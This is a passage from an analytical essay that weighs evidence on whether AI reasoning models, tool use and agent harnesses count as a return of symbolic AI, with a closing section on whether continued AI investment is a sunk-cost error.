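Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University has questioned whether the text reasoning models write means what it seems to mean. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through mazes. Each training example included a record of the steps taken by A*, a search algorithm that expands the state with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance left. Because these records have an exact meaning, a program could check every line that a trained network wrote.

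The networks sometimes reached a correct path after writing an invalid search. The researchers then trained other networks on mazes that were each paired with another maze's search record. These networks solved about as many mazes as the ones trained on the right records, and did better on some unfamiliar kinds of maze. Although the text they wrote looked like a search record, it can't have served as a list of states on the way to the solution.

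This result seriously weakens the case for treating a chain of thought as a symbolic search simply because it reads like one. It's less certain how far the result applies to R1 or o3. The maze networks learned by imitating complete records and received no score for whether the text was useful, whereas reinforcement learning on final answers favors text that helps the model succeed, whatever the text appears to mean. The placeholder experiment with Llama also shows that content can matter, since filler of the same length didn't help on Countdown.

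The two results can be reconciled. A search record from the wrong maze still has the structure of a search, and Llama learned as well from examples with wrong answers as from correct ones. In both cases, the form of the text mattered more than its accuracy. But the Countdown network then wrote about the numbers in its own problem, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when this led to the target. A good test of a large reasoning model would be to change one intermediate result in its chain of thought and check whether the answer changes to match.

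### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its critics

The most widely discussed evidence against reasoning models came from Apple in June 2025. For *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested models including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

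On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models. Reasoning models were ahead at medium difficulty, and both kinds failed completely on the hardest puzzles. As the reasoning models approached the point of failure, they wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Even giving them the exact procedure for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help much.

Critics soon found problems with the test. Alex Lawsen listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author of his reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He later described the reply as a joke, but two of its objections were worth taking seriously. A complete solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits. In the river-crossing puzzles, pairs of people must cross in a small boat under certain restrictions. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat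 for three, but Apple counted the models' answers to those puzzles as failures.

The objection about length explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi result. The table assumes 10 tokens per move and 99.9% accuracy on each move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed for the list | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
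| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically zero |

In Apple's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens, which was easily enough to list a 10-disk solution but not a 15-disk one. A model that is very reliable at each move would still fail most 10-disk puzzles, so a sharp fall in the score doesn't require a sudden loss of ability.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of Apple's puzzles. Even when models could solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, which removed length as an obstacle, they began to fail at about eight disks. But they solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when a solution existed. Apple's river-crossing result was therefore largely due to a flaw in the test, while its Tower of Hanoi result reflected a real weakness in the models of early 2025.

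That weakness has little to do with search. The Tower of Hanoi has a short, well-known procedure that always gives the next correct move, so the player doesn't need to search. The models failed at following exact rules over many steps, which is what symbolic programs do best. An ordinary program would solve the 15-disk puzzle at once, and an exhaustive search of the river-crossing puzzles would have shown that some had no solution.

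All the models in these tests are now several generations old. ARC-AGI-3's games test exploration better than the Tower of Hanoi does, and the best scores on them rose steeply during 2026. This makes Apple's results weak evidence of a lasting limit on what reasoning models can work out, though the higher scores don't show that a late-2026 model could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake.

### The weak and strong readings for a model working alone

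The weaker claim, that reasoning models consider alternatives and abandon lines of reasoning that fail, is largely correct. R1 does this in its chains of thought, the Countdown networks do it measurably, and it helps them solve problems. But the maze experiments suggest that the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer, so it is safer to say that the models behave this way than that their text works like the states of a search program.

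There is no good evidence for the strong reading. A model working alone has no separate program to control what it tries next and no stated rules that prevent an impossible step. After training, it usually has no exact test of success, and it can't guarantee that it has covered every option. DeepSeek tried to build something close to the "GPT-Go" that d'Avila Garcez imagined, abandoned it, and matched o1 on AIME without it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published enough to rule out a hidden search program in every model, but the performance of o1 and o3 doesn't require one.

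Critics who cite Apple's results should also be reluctant to adopt the strong reading. If reasoning models ran a symbolic search with exact rules, they would not fail at a procedure that a few lines of code can carry out. Critics can't consistently call the same model both a return to symbolic AI and an example of what goes wrong without it, unless the symbolic part is outside the chain of thought.

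R1 also gives reason to doubt that the weak reading helps the critics' argument about spending. It learned to backtrack through reinforcement learning, after hand-written search had failed to scale. Symbolic programs may still deserve some credit if companies have used them to write training examples, as in Stream of Search. But in Qin and colleagues' experiment, the network that copied a search program stopped improving as it was made larger, and it outperformed the program only when reinforcement learning let it depart from what it had copied.

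## Tools, solvers and control programs around the model

Companies rarely offer a reasoning model on its own. Other software lets the model run code, search the web and edit files, and a control program passes requests and results between the model and these tools. People designed these parts and wrote their rules, so the claim that symbolic AI has returned is much stronger for whole systems than for the networks inside them.

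### Marcus's argument

*How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* contains Marcus's fullest case for that claim. It has five steps:

1. Neural networks learn well but generalize badly, while symbolic programs generalize well but don't learn.
2. Scaling up pretraining has not cured language models of inventing facts or making mistakes in reasoning.
3. Companies have therefore added symbolic parts. In 2023, for example, OpenAI introduced Code Interpreter, which lets a model write a Python program and have an ordinary interpreter run it.
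4. Models score much higher with these parts than without them.
5. Much of the recent progress therefore comes from symbolic tools, and companies building giant data centers have probably misunderstood what is driving it.

Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, shows how a trained network and a written program generalize differently, using a small network trained to copy four-digit binary numbers that all end in 0. The network copies new numbers ending in 0 correctly, but it turns 1111 into 1110 because the last digit was always 0 in training. A program that computes *f*(*x*) = *x* gives the right output for every number, including ones nobody has tried. The example shows a kind of mistake to look for in language models, but they may not make it, since they are far more complex than this network.

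Whether a Python interpreter makes a system neurosymbolic depends partly on how the term is defined. Chollet, whom Marcus quotes, says it obviously does. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus leave open whether an interpreter counts in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true. A SAT solver searches for the answer itself, whereas an interpreter runs whatever program the network has written, so the network must already have found a method.

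Belle and Marcus also argue from principle that a solver separate from the model is "unavoidable". Logical reasoning should still work when someone renames the variables in a problem, but language models can fail on small variations of familiar problems. In one design they describe, the model translates a puzzle into logical formulas and a solver works out the answer. Their evidence comes from models of 2025 and earlier, though, and a weakness in those models doesn't show that every future network will have it. They don't claim that symbols are enough, and they admit that early tests of models with tools gave mixed results.

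### Scores with and without tools

The evidence that impressed Marcus most was a chart xAI published when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025. It showed the model's scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than 100 subjects. Marcus pointed out that the scores without tools were flattening far below the maximum, and that tools raised them sharply.

Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* gives the figures for Grok 4. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds figures for two rivals. The last row comes from *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a page of results for a Claude model from April 2026.

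| Model | Without tools | With tools | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 21.0% | 24.9% | 3.9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 26.9% | 5.3 points |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% | 13.2 points |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 points |

Tools helped all four models, as Marcus says, but xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) shows that the tools included internet search as well as Python. Looking up a fact about ancient history is not symbolic reasoning, and the chart doesn't show how much of the improvement came from search and how much from Python.

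The gain from tools also depended on the network. Grok 4 gained more than three times as many points as o3, although both could run code and search the web. xAI had used reinforcement learning to teach Grok 4 when and how to use its tools, in a training run with more than ten times as much compute as xAI's earlier runs. The difference between the two columns is therefore partly a result of scaling, although Marcus presents it as an alternative to scaling.

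Mythos Preview is a bigger problem for Marcus's reading of the chart, because it scored 18 points higher without tools than Grok 4 had with them. The flattening he saw in July 2025 was not a lasting limit on what networks could do alone. Some of the improvement may be spurious, since the questions are public and answers may have reached the training data. Anthropic blocked websites that discuss the test, but this protects only the score with tools.

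Marcus also cites a mathematics contest in which using Python raised scores a lot. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, an assessment that xAI paid for but did not control, recommends ignoring scores obtained this way. One contest problem asks how many ordered triples of whole numbers from 1 to 729 have cubes that add up to a multiple of 2,187. There are about 387 million triples, so a person has to find a clever argument, while a short program can count the ones that qualify. The contest scores are good evidence that models should have Python, but they are a poor measure of mathematical reasoning, because the program removes the difficulty that the contest was testing.

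### Whether Marcus changed his thesis

Some readers thought Marcus was claiming victory for a much weaker idea than the one he had defended. They objected that he had spent years calling large language models the wrong approach and was now taking credit for one that could use a calculator. In the discussion thread *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one commenter called Marcus's essay a surrender and said that by this standard the big AI companies had been winning since 2022.

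Marcus replies by quoting his 2018 paper *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, where he wrote that researchers should keep deep learning, "not as a universal solvent, but simply as one tool among many". His 2020 paper also counts AlphaGo and Google Search as successful hybrids. His opponents did sometimes reject hybrids altogether. Hinton told an audience in 2018 that recent progress had come from "sucking in data, not from people putting programs inside", though Code Interpreter successfully combines a model with a program.

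The reply therefore shows that Marcus wanted hybrids all along, but not that he wanted this kind. In 2018 he proposed using deep learning for perception and symbolic systems for inference and abstraction. When o3 uses Python, the network analyzes the problem, chooses a method, writes the program and interprets the result. The Python interpreter executes the program exactly, which is valuable but only a small part of what Marcus had assigned to symbolic systems.

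In 2020, Marcus made an even stronger claim, that AI systems would "forever resemble GPT-2" unless they reasoned over detailed internal models of the world and drew on substantial knowledge. Nobody has built such a model into o3 by hand, and it doesn't resemble GPT-2. Marcus could answer that o3 has learned one, but then it would again be hard to say what result would count against him. He later described his 2022 essay on X as arguing that pure scaling would not reach general intelligence and that developers would need to start including symbolic tools. Developers did include them, so this more modest claim has held up well. He accepts that attaching an interpreter falls short of the deeper integration he wants.

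*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) gave 18 models questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The best five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but they averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on groups of related questions. This supports Marcus's complaint about reliability. But the results fit his old division of labor badly, because 73% of the wrong answers were failures of visual perception, which he had thought neural networks did well, and a logical solver can't count mugs that the network has missed.

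### How real systems divide the work

Marcus's argument is stronger for systems in which a program does more than run code on request. The designs below all combine a neural network with hand-written software, but the software's role varies widely.

| System | What the network does | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Suggests extra points and lines to draw | Deduces everything that follows by rules of geometry |
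| AlphaProof | Suggests the next step of a proof and estimates which unfinished proofs are promising | Checks each step and searches through the possible proofs |
| AlphaEvolve | Suggests changes to a computer program | Runs and scores each version, and picks which ones to develop further |
| LLM-Modulo | Proposes a complete plan | Checks the plan and reports its faults |
| Coding agent | Chooses actions and writes the code | Carries out the actions, enforces permissions and keeps the record |

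AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind introduced in January 2024, is the clearest hybrid of a neural network and a deduction program. For example, the task might be to prove that a triangle with equal sides *AB* and *AC* has equal angles at *B* and *C*. If the deduction program can't find a proof, the network might add a point *D* at the midpoint of *BC*. Triangles *ABD* and *ACD* then have three pairs of equal sides, so the program can deduce that the angles are equal.

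DeepMind tested the parts separately on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. The deduction program solved 14 by itself and 15 when GPT-4 suggested the constructions. It solved 25 when the suggestions came from DeepMind's own network, trained on millions of proofs that the deduction program had generated. GPT-4 alone solved none. Reaching 25 required both the symbolic program and a network with the right training.

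AlphaProof uses Lean, a proof assistant in which every step of a proof must follow from stated rules. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write them as 2*m* and 2*n* and look for a number whose double is their sum. Lean accepts the step if the network proposes *m* + *n*, but rejects it if the network proposes *m* × *n*, and the search then tries something else. At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof and a newer AlphaGeometry together solved four of the six problems and scored one point short of a gold medal. Three days after the announcement, Marcus predicted in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024) that generative AI would "soon flame out".

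AlphaEvolve searches for better computer programs. Its control program stores the best versions found so far and shows some of them to a language model, which proposes changes. Another program then runs and scores the changed versions. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Both the evolutionary search and the language model contributed to its results, which got worse when DeepMind removed the search or used only a small model.

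Subbarao Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo rests on a more pessimistic view of language models. The model only guesses, and exact checkers decide whether a plan works. In a 2024 paper, Kambhampati and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 82% of a set of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds of this feedback. The figure fell to about 10% when they disguised the same problems by renaming the objects and actions. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, a 2025 article in Communications of the ACM, Marcus credits Kambhampati as perhaps the first to find in o1 the kind of weakness that Apple later reported in other reasoning models.

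The checker was just as good at the disguised problems, so the drop in performance came from the network's guesses. The checker can only accept a correct plan if the network proposes one. If a network proposes a correct plan 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, it has a 79% chance of producing at least one in 15 attempts. If its success rate is 0.7%, the chance is 10%.

### Coding agents

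The software that turns a language model into a coding agent, usually called a harness, runs a simple loop:

1. It sends the network the user's request, a description of the tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The network replies with a final answer or asks for a tool, for example to run the program's tests.
3. The harness checks that the user permits the action, carries it out and adds the result to the record.
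4. The loop starts again, unless the network has finished or reached a limit.

Anthropic's Claude Code is the best-known example. Its source code leaked in 2026, and Marcus's *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* describes a part of it with 3,167 lines, 486 branch points and IF-THEN conditions nested up to 12 levels deep. Marcus calls this classical symbolic AI and concludes that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic. In a May 2026 post, he welcomed the companies' turn to harnesses.

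Counting branches in the code doesn't show how much the code contributes. Marcus observed in 2020 that symbolic operations underlie every web browser and operating system, as well as the software that runs neural networks. If IF-THEN rules were enough to make a system neurosymbolic, GPT-2 would be neurosymbolic too, but he calls it a pure language model. It is more useful to ask which decisions the code makes. In a coding agent, the network usually chooses what to try next and when to give up, so the harness has less control over the search than the programs in AlphaProof or AlphaEvolve do.

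Marcus's praise suggests that the network mattered. He wrote soon afterwards that Claude Code was impressive, "in particular version 4.6", which is the version number of the Claude model, not the harness. In July 2025, when coding agents already had harnesses, he had written that the agents "inevitably fall apart" on complex tasks. The models have improved since then, although the harnesses may have too.

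Testers can separate the network's contribution from the harness's by running different networks in the same harness. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) did this with 161 tasks about scientific images and gave every model the same tools. The best score was 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59%, although Claude used tools 3.6 times as often. More intelligent models tended to use tools less, which is the opposite of what one would expect if tool use were the main source of ability.

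Testers can also change the harness and keep the network. In the ARC-AGI-3 runs, a better harness raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 30 points. The best score on the standard setup had risen by more than twice as much since March, and most of that rise must have come from the networks. The 30-point gain may also have depended on a strong network, since the March models might have gained little from the same harness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits an earlier model's results to research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, although OpenAI sells models and so has a reason to emphasize them.

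### The Tufts experiment

In February 2026, Timothy Duggan, Pierrick Lorang, Hong Lu and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University compared a hybrid system with pure neural networks on the Tower of Hanoi. The pure networks were vision-language-action models (VLAs), which use camera images and instructions to control a robot. The hybrid used neural networks to recognize patterns and a symbolic planner to work out the moves.

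Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reports these success rates:

| Task | Hybrid | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% | 34% |
| Four blocks, not seen in training | 78% | 0% |

The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy.

The four-block result is more informative than the three-block one. Three blocks take at least 7 moves and four take at least 15, so any robot that sometimes drops a block will do worse with four. If the VLA's chance of success on each move had stayed the same, its score would have fallen from 34% to about 10%. It fell to zero, which suggests that the model had not learned a procedure it could extend to four blocks. By the same calculation, the hybrid should have scored about 90%, but it scored 78%, so the longer task added some difficulty that a correct plan did not remove.

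This is good evidence for using a planner when a task has exact rules and a robot has little training data, but weak evidence about scaling. Robotics models are very different from frontier language models, and the researchers did not test whether larger robotics models did better. Marcus acknowledges that the hybrid was built for this purpose. Someone had to choose a representation that made the puzzle easy to plan, whereas a general system would have to find its own. A coding agent could also write a short Hanoi program, in which case the network would have supplied the procedure.

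### Olympiad results without a proof checker

Google DeepMind's entries in the 2024 and 2025 International Mathematical Olympiads come close to testing whether the best systems get worse at mathematics without symbolic components. In 2024 the company relied on Lean and a geometry program. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof needed up to three days for some of them. In 2025 the company entered Deep Think, a version of its Gemini model, which read the problems and wrote its proofs in English within the contest's time limit of two 4.5-hour sessions. Deep Think solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental reasoning model that had no tools or internet access.

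Neither system used a proof checker during the contest. The symbolic parts had been useful in 2024, but a year later DeepMind did better without them. However, Epoch AI notes that experts rated the first five problems of 2025 as unusually easy, and none of these systems solved the sixth. Deep Think also explored several lines of reasoning in parallel, so some software outside the network may have managed them. Either company could also have used a checker to score proofs during training. Still, the results show that a system can write Olympiad proofs without using an exact solver while it answers.

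A third result from that Olympiad supports the critics more. Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported that he and a colleague had reached the same score with the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only prompts and a control program. The program had the model write a proof, criticize it, correct it and check it again. MathArena, an independent testing project, had scored the same model at about 31%, even though it let the model pick the best of 32 attempts. Epoch AI did not check Yang's result in depth but found it entirely plausible.

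If the result is right, a hand-written control program more than doubled the score of an unchanged network. Marcus says companies get this kind of gain from software outside the model. But the program contained no mathematical knowledge and relied on the network to find the mistakes. The system had a separate controller but no stated rules for valid steps and no exact test of success, so the result supports the claim about control much better than the claim about symbolic reasoning.

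### What Lean did in 2026

Lean can contribute to a proof in three ways. It can guide the search by rejecting invalid steps while the system works, as in AlphaProof. It can score attempts during training, after which the network may be able to work without it. Or it can certify a finished proof, which makes the result trustworthy but does not help find the proof.

Formal tools are known to have certified the famous proofs of 2026, but it is not established that they guided the search for those proofs. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture with a Lean version. Physical Superintelligence's proof about quantum computing also has a Lean certificate, and human experts have worked through it. Kelly and colleagues mention formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a Lean formalization of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis.

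None of this shows how the systems found their proofs. An agent might check every intermediate claim in Lean and abandon the ones that fail, or it might write the whole argument in English and translate it at the end. The final certificate would look the same in both cases. Outsiders would need a record of the agent's work to tell which method it used, including when it first called Lean and whether it changed its approach after a failed check.

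These proofs therefore don't settle the question for either side. They can't show that networks did all the reasoning, because agents that can run code could easily have used Lean. But critics who credit Lean with the discoveries are also assuming this without evidence. The 2025 Olympiad remains the better test because the companies said which tools their systems had not used.

### Whether useful symbols mean that scaling failed

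Marcus writes that recent improvements probably come from symbolic tools "rather than scaling". This treats the two as rivals, but a tool can make a better network more valuable. Suppose a control program lets a network try a problem 20 times, and an exact checker recognizes any correct answer. If the attempts are independent, the chances of success are as follows:

| | One attempt | 20 attempts with a checker |
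|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 1% | 18% |
| Larger network | 5% | 64% |

The larger network adds 4 points without the checker and 46 points with it. Someone who compared only the columns would credit the checker, and someone who compared only the rows would credit the network. The company would want both, and adding the checker would give it more reason to train the larger network.

But if the smaller network already succeeded half the time, 20 attempts with a checker would solve practically every problem, and a larger network would add almost nothing. Symbolic parts can also reduce the amount of training data needed. In a Nature article that Scientific American reprinted, Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who worked at MIT, says that a pure network needs 700,000 examples to answer questions about objects in a scene with 99% accuracy, and that her hybrid needs a tenth as many. With 1% of the 700,000,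 the hybrid reaches 92%.

Although symbolic parts help, one also has to know whether a larger network still improves the complete system before concluding that scaling has failed. A larger network did improve the system in AlphaEvolve and on ARC-AGI-3.

### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known argument against building human knowledge into AI, is also an argument for search and learning. Sutton bases it on 70 years of AI research, in which he repeatedly finds that building researchers' own understanding into a program helps at first, but progress then levels off and a method that can use more computing power overtakes it.

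His first example is the chess computer that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In Go, researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, but search and learning from self-play later proved far better. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods similarly replaced rules about the vocal tract and the edges of objects.

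Sutton's distinction does not match the one between neural and symbolic AI. The 1997 chess program was clearly symbolic, with explicit states and rules and a separate control program, yet he counts it as a success for computation. By his standard, AlphaProof is a good design because both its network and its search can use more compute, whereas hand-written advice on how to prove theorems would be a bad one.

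Marcus rejects much of Sutton's argument. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he objects that Sutton's examples come from closed-ended domains with fixed tasks, such as games and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. He doubts that a system without built-in knowledge could solve a one-off problem like the one on Apollo 13, when engineers had to improvise an air filter before the astronauts ran out of breathable air. In *Game over for pure LLMs*, he still calls Sutton's thesis overstated.

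This objection was reasonable in 2020, when GPT-2, given a story about six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, could put the total at seventeen. It is weaker now that language models trained at scale can handle a wide range of open-ended requests. It also applies to Marcus's own evidence, because symbolic programs have contributed most in Go, geometry, formal proof and the Tower of Hanoi, which are all closed domains with exact rules. In the open-ended work of a coding agent, the network makes most of the decisions.

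Sutton's views don't fully support the companies either. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers (2026) quotes this remark in a talk on the human-knowledge loophole in the bitter lesson. Marcus welcomed Sutton's criticism of language models but noted that Sutton puts more weight on reinforcement learning, while he puts more on innate constraints and neurosymbolic methods. Sutton hasn't moved towards hybrids, and said in 2025 that adding a more manually crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake". According to The Tech (2026), he told an audience at MIT that an agent's design should contain as little human knowledge as possible.

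Sutton's essay implies that general tools used with today's models, such as a Python interpreter or Lean, should last, because they contain little advice about how to solve any particular problem and better networks can make more use of them. It also implies that detailed rules that compensate for a model's present weaknesses should become unnecessary. If Sutton is right, Anthropic will be able to delete many of the rules that guide or correct Claude's choices as its models improve, but if Marcus is right, it will need more of them.

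## What makes continued spending a sunk-cost error

A company that ignores Marcus's advice to invest in hybrids may disagree with him about what will work. It commits the sunk-cost error only if the money it has already spent is part of its reason for continuing.

### The rule and an example

Only future costs and benefits should affect a decision, because no choice made today can bring back money that is gone. Suppose a company has spent $50 billion on a project, can't recover any of it, and needs another $20 billion to finish.

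| Value of the finished project | Result if the company finishes | Result if it stops | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | Loses $40 billion | Loses $50 billion | Finish |
| $15 billion | Loses $55 billion | Loses $50 billion | Stop |

In the first case the company should finish, even though the project as a whole loses $40 billion. The $50 billion is gone either way, so finishing pays whenever the result is worth more than $20 billion. Critics make the same error when they argue that a company must stop *because* it has already lost $50 billion.

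The example assumes that the company has no better use for the $20 billion. If spending it on another project would earn $35 billion, the company should switch even in the first case. Some of the past spending may also be recoverable. If a buyer would pay $12 billion for the half-finished project, selling would be better than finishing, which brings in only $10 billion more than it costs.

Much of what AI companies spend isn't sunk. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), Andy Wu of Harvard Business School points out that every question to ChatGPT costs OpenAI money. A company can avoid that cost by serving fewer users, so it should count in any decision about the future.

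### How strong the psychological evidence is

In one of the best-known sunk-cost experiments, Arkes and Blumer (1985, *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*) asked students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ticket for one ski trip and a $50 ticket for another that they expected to enjoy more. Both trips turned out to be on the same weekend, and the students could not return or sell either ticket. Of 61 students, 33 chose the $100 trip.

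In another question, closer to the dispute about AI, students imagined running an airline company that had spent 90% of a $10 million budget on a plane invisible to radar when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the remaining $1 million. When the company had not started and the whole project would cost $1 million, only 10 of 60 said they would spend it.

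Arkes and Blumer realized that a $1 million plane might sound inferior, so they asked another group about starting a $10 million project. Again, 10 of 60 said yes. But this group had to spend $10 million to get its plane, while the first group had to spend only $1 million. Neither comparison kept both the remaining cost and the plane's quality the same. Some students may have sensibly thought that $1 million was a low price for a nearly finished $10 million plane, although it was unclear who would buy it when a rival had a better one.

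An experiment with real money gave a weaker result. A theater sold season tickets for $15, $13 or $8 in random order. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discounted groups. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The experiment had only 54 buyers, and a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one, which is odd if the effect depends on the amount sunk.

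Barry Staw's 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment suggests that personal responsibility is one reason people keep funding a failing choice. Business students learned how an earlier decision to fund one of a company's two divisions had turned out, then split another $20 million in research money between the divisions. Those who had made the earlier decision themselves and seen it do badly gave the chosen division about $13 million, while the other groups gave it about $9 million. The students who gave more may have wanted to prove that their first decision had been sound.

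The standard example outside the laboratory is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding long after its commercial prospects looked poor, and some people call the error the Concorde fallacy. But when Britain's government wanted to cancel the project in 1964, it hesitated partly because its treaty with France had no provision for withdrawal. Damages for breaking a treaty are a future cost, so avoiding them is a legitimate reason to continue.

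Gwern, an early advocate of the scaling hypothesis, reviewed the literature on sunk costs in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* He argues that many supposed examples aren't errors, and that reluctance to quit may help people by giving them time to learn. He finds the convincing cases mostly in organizations, where he thinks competition and other non-psychological causes are probably responsible. Later research does support the basic tendency. *Sunk cost fallacy*, an encyclopedia entry from BehavioralEconomics.com, cites a 2018 finding that rats, mice and people are all sensitive to sunk costs once they have decided to pursue a reward, and a 2021 finding that a capacity for reflection can reduce the behavior. Executives may well feel the same pull, but these experiments can't show how much it affects a company with a board, lenders and competitors.

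### The charge against AI companies

Named critics rarely make the sunk-cost charge explicitly. The closest Marcus comes is in *A trillion dollars is a terrible thing to waste*, from late 2025, where he complains that the big AI companies "keep doing the same experiment over and over", building larger models in the hope of reaching general intelligence. From the outside, a sunk-cost error looks like persisting after repeated failure, but Marcus doesn't use the term there, and he gives investors a different motive. Venture capitalists collect a management fee of about 2% a year, or $20 million on a $1 billion fund, whether or not their investments succeed. Their clients bear the losses, so backing a doomed project could be rational for the fund's managers.

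Two readers of Marcus's newsletter were blunter. One expected companies to "double and triple down", and another, who claims a background in behavioral science, wrote that sunk-cost and confirmation-bias fallacies were "alive and kicking in AI land". The second comment doesn't include an example of a company making a decision for this reason.

Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, comes close to accusing the industry of a sunk-cost error in the institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*. She says the industry has "locked into this large-scale AI paradigm", with high upfront costs and unproven profits. She attributes this to cloud companies, which have dominated AI research for a decade and can bear these costs more easily than smaller rivals. That gives them a commercial reason to prefer expensive methods, regardless of what they have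 already spent.

Other critics dispute the forecast. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Storm (2025) argues that a planned $5 trillion of data-center investment between 2026 and 2030 will not pay off, and blames the spending on irrational enthusiasm and the fear of missing out. LeCun told an audience at Brown University (2026) that hundreds of billions of dollars depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence, an expectation he called "complete BS". Raffel, in *When will language models be good enough?*, compares language models with supersonic airliners, which were technically possible but cost too much for the time they saved. Concorde here illustrates a different point, that the cost of further improvement can outgrow its benefit.

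Ed Zitron, one of the industry's harshest financial critics, writes in *The More You Buy, The More You Lose* (Where's Your Ed At) that the big data-center companies "will have sunk" more than $1.3 trillion. The phrase describes how much they will have spent but doesn't explain their reasons for spending it. In *AI is too expensive* (Where's Your Ed At), he imagines them eventually saying that their first few years of spending were not very useful but that what they built later was. A company that argued this way would be writing off its past spending and defending its later spending on its merits, which is the opposite of a sunk-cost error.

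### Other reasons to keep spending

Several other motives could produce the same steady rise in spending. They differ in what would make a company change course.

| Why the company continues | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Sunk-cost error | Continue even when its own forecasts favor stopping, although it would not start the same project today |
| Over-optimistic forecast | Start the same project today, and cut back once it accepts a lower forecast |
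| Race | Slow down if it could be sure that its rivals would too |
| Keeping an option open | Spend in stages, and give up if a trial goes badly |
| Useful existing assets | Finish and fill the sites it has, but not start similar ones from nothing |
| Speculative bubble | Spend while investors reward it, and stop when they no longer do |

Marcus and Sam Altman disagree about what further spending on AI will earn, and neither man's argument depends on money already spent. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) quotes Altman as seeing "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future", because AI is getting cheaper and each gain in intelligence is worth more than the last. The paper notes that he has a clear agenda, but finds that exponential growth in training budgets could be profitable if efficiency keeps improving quickly and data doesn't run short.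 In a June 2026 op-ed described by Fortune, Marcus argues that because the companies are all building more or less the same product, they face price wars and high operating costs, with low or even negative margins.

Sunk costs can also distort forecasts. When Arkes and Blumer asked students to estimate the radar-proof plane's chance of financial success, those who had already invested estimated 41% on average, compared with 34% for those who had not. An executive could therefore sincerely believe an optimistic forecast and still be making the error. A company could check for this by having people who weren't involved in the earlier spending prepare a second forecast from the same data.

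In a race, each step can be reasonable even when the total spending is absurd. In the economist Martin Shubik's dollar auction, the highest bidder wins a dollar, but the two highest bidders must both pay their bids. Someone who has bid 95 cents and is outbid at $1 can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the rival gives up. Raising the bid costs at most 10 cents more for a chance at a dollar, but if both bidders keep reasoning this way, each can end up paying more than a dollar.

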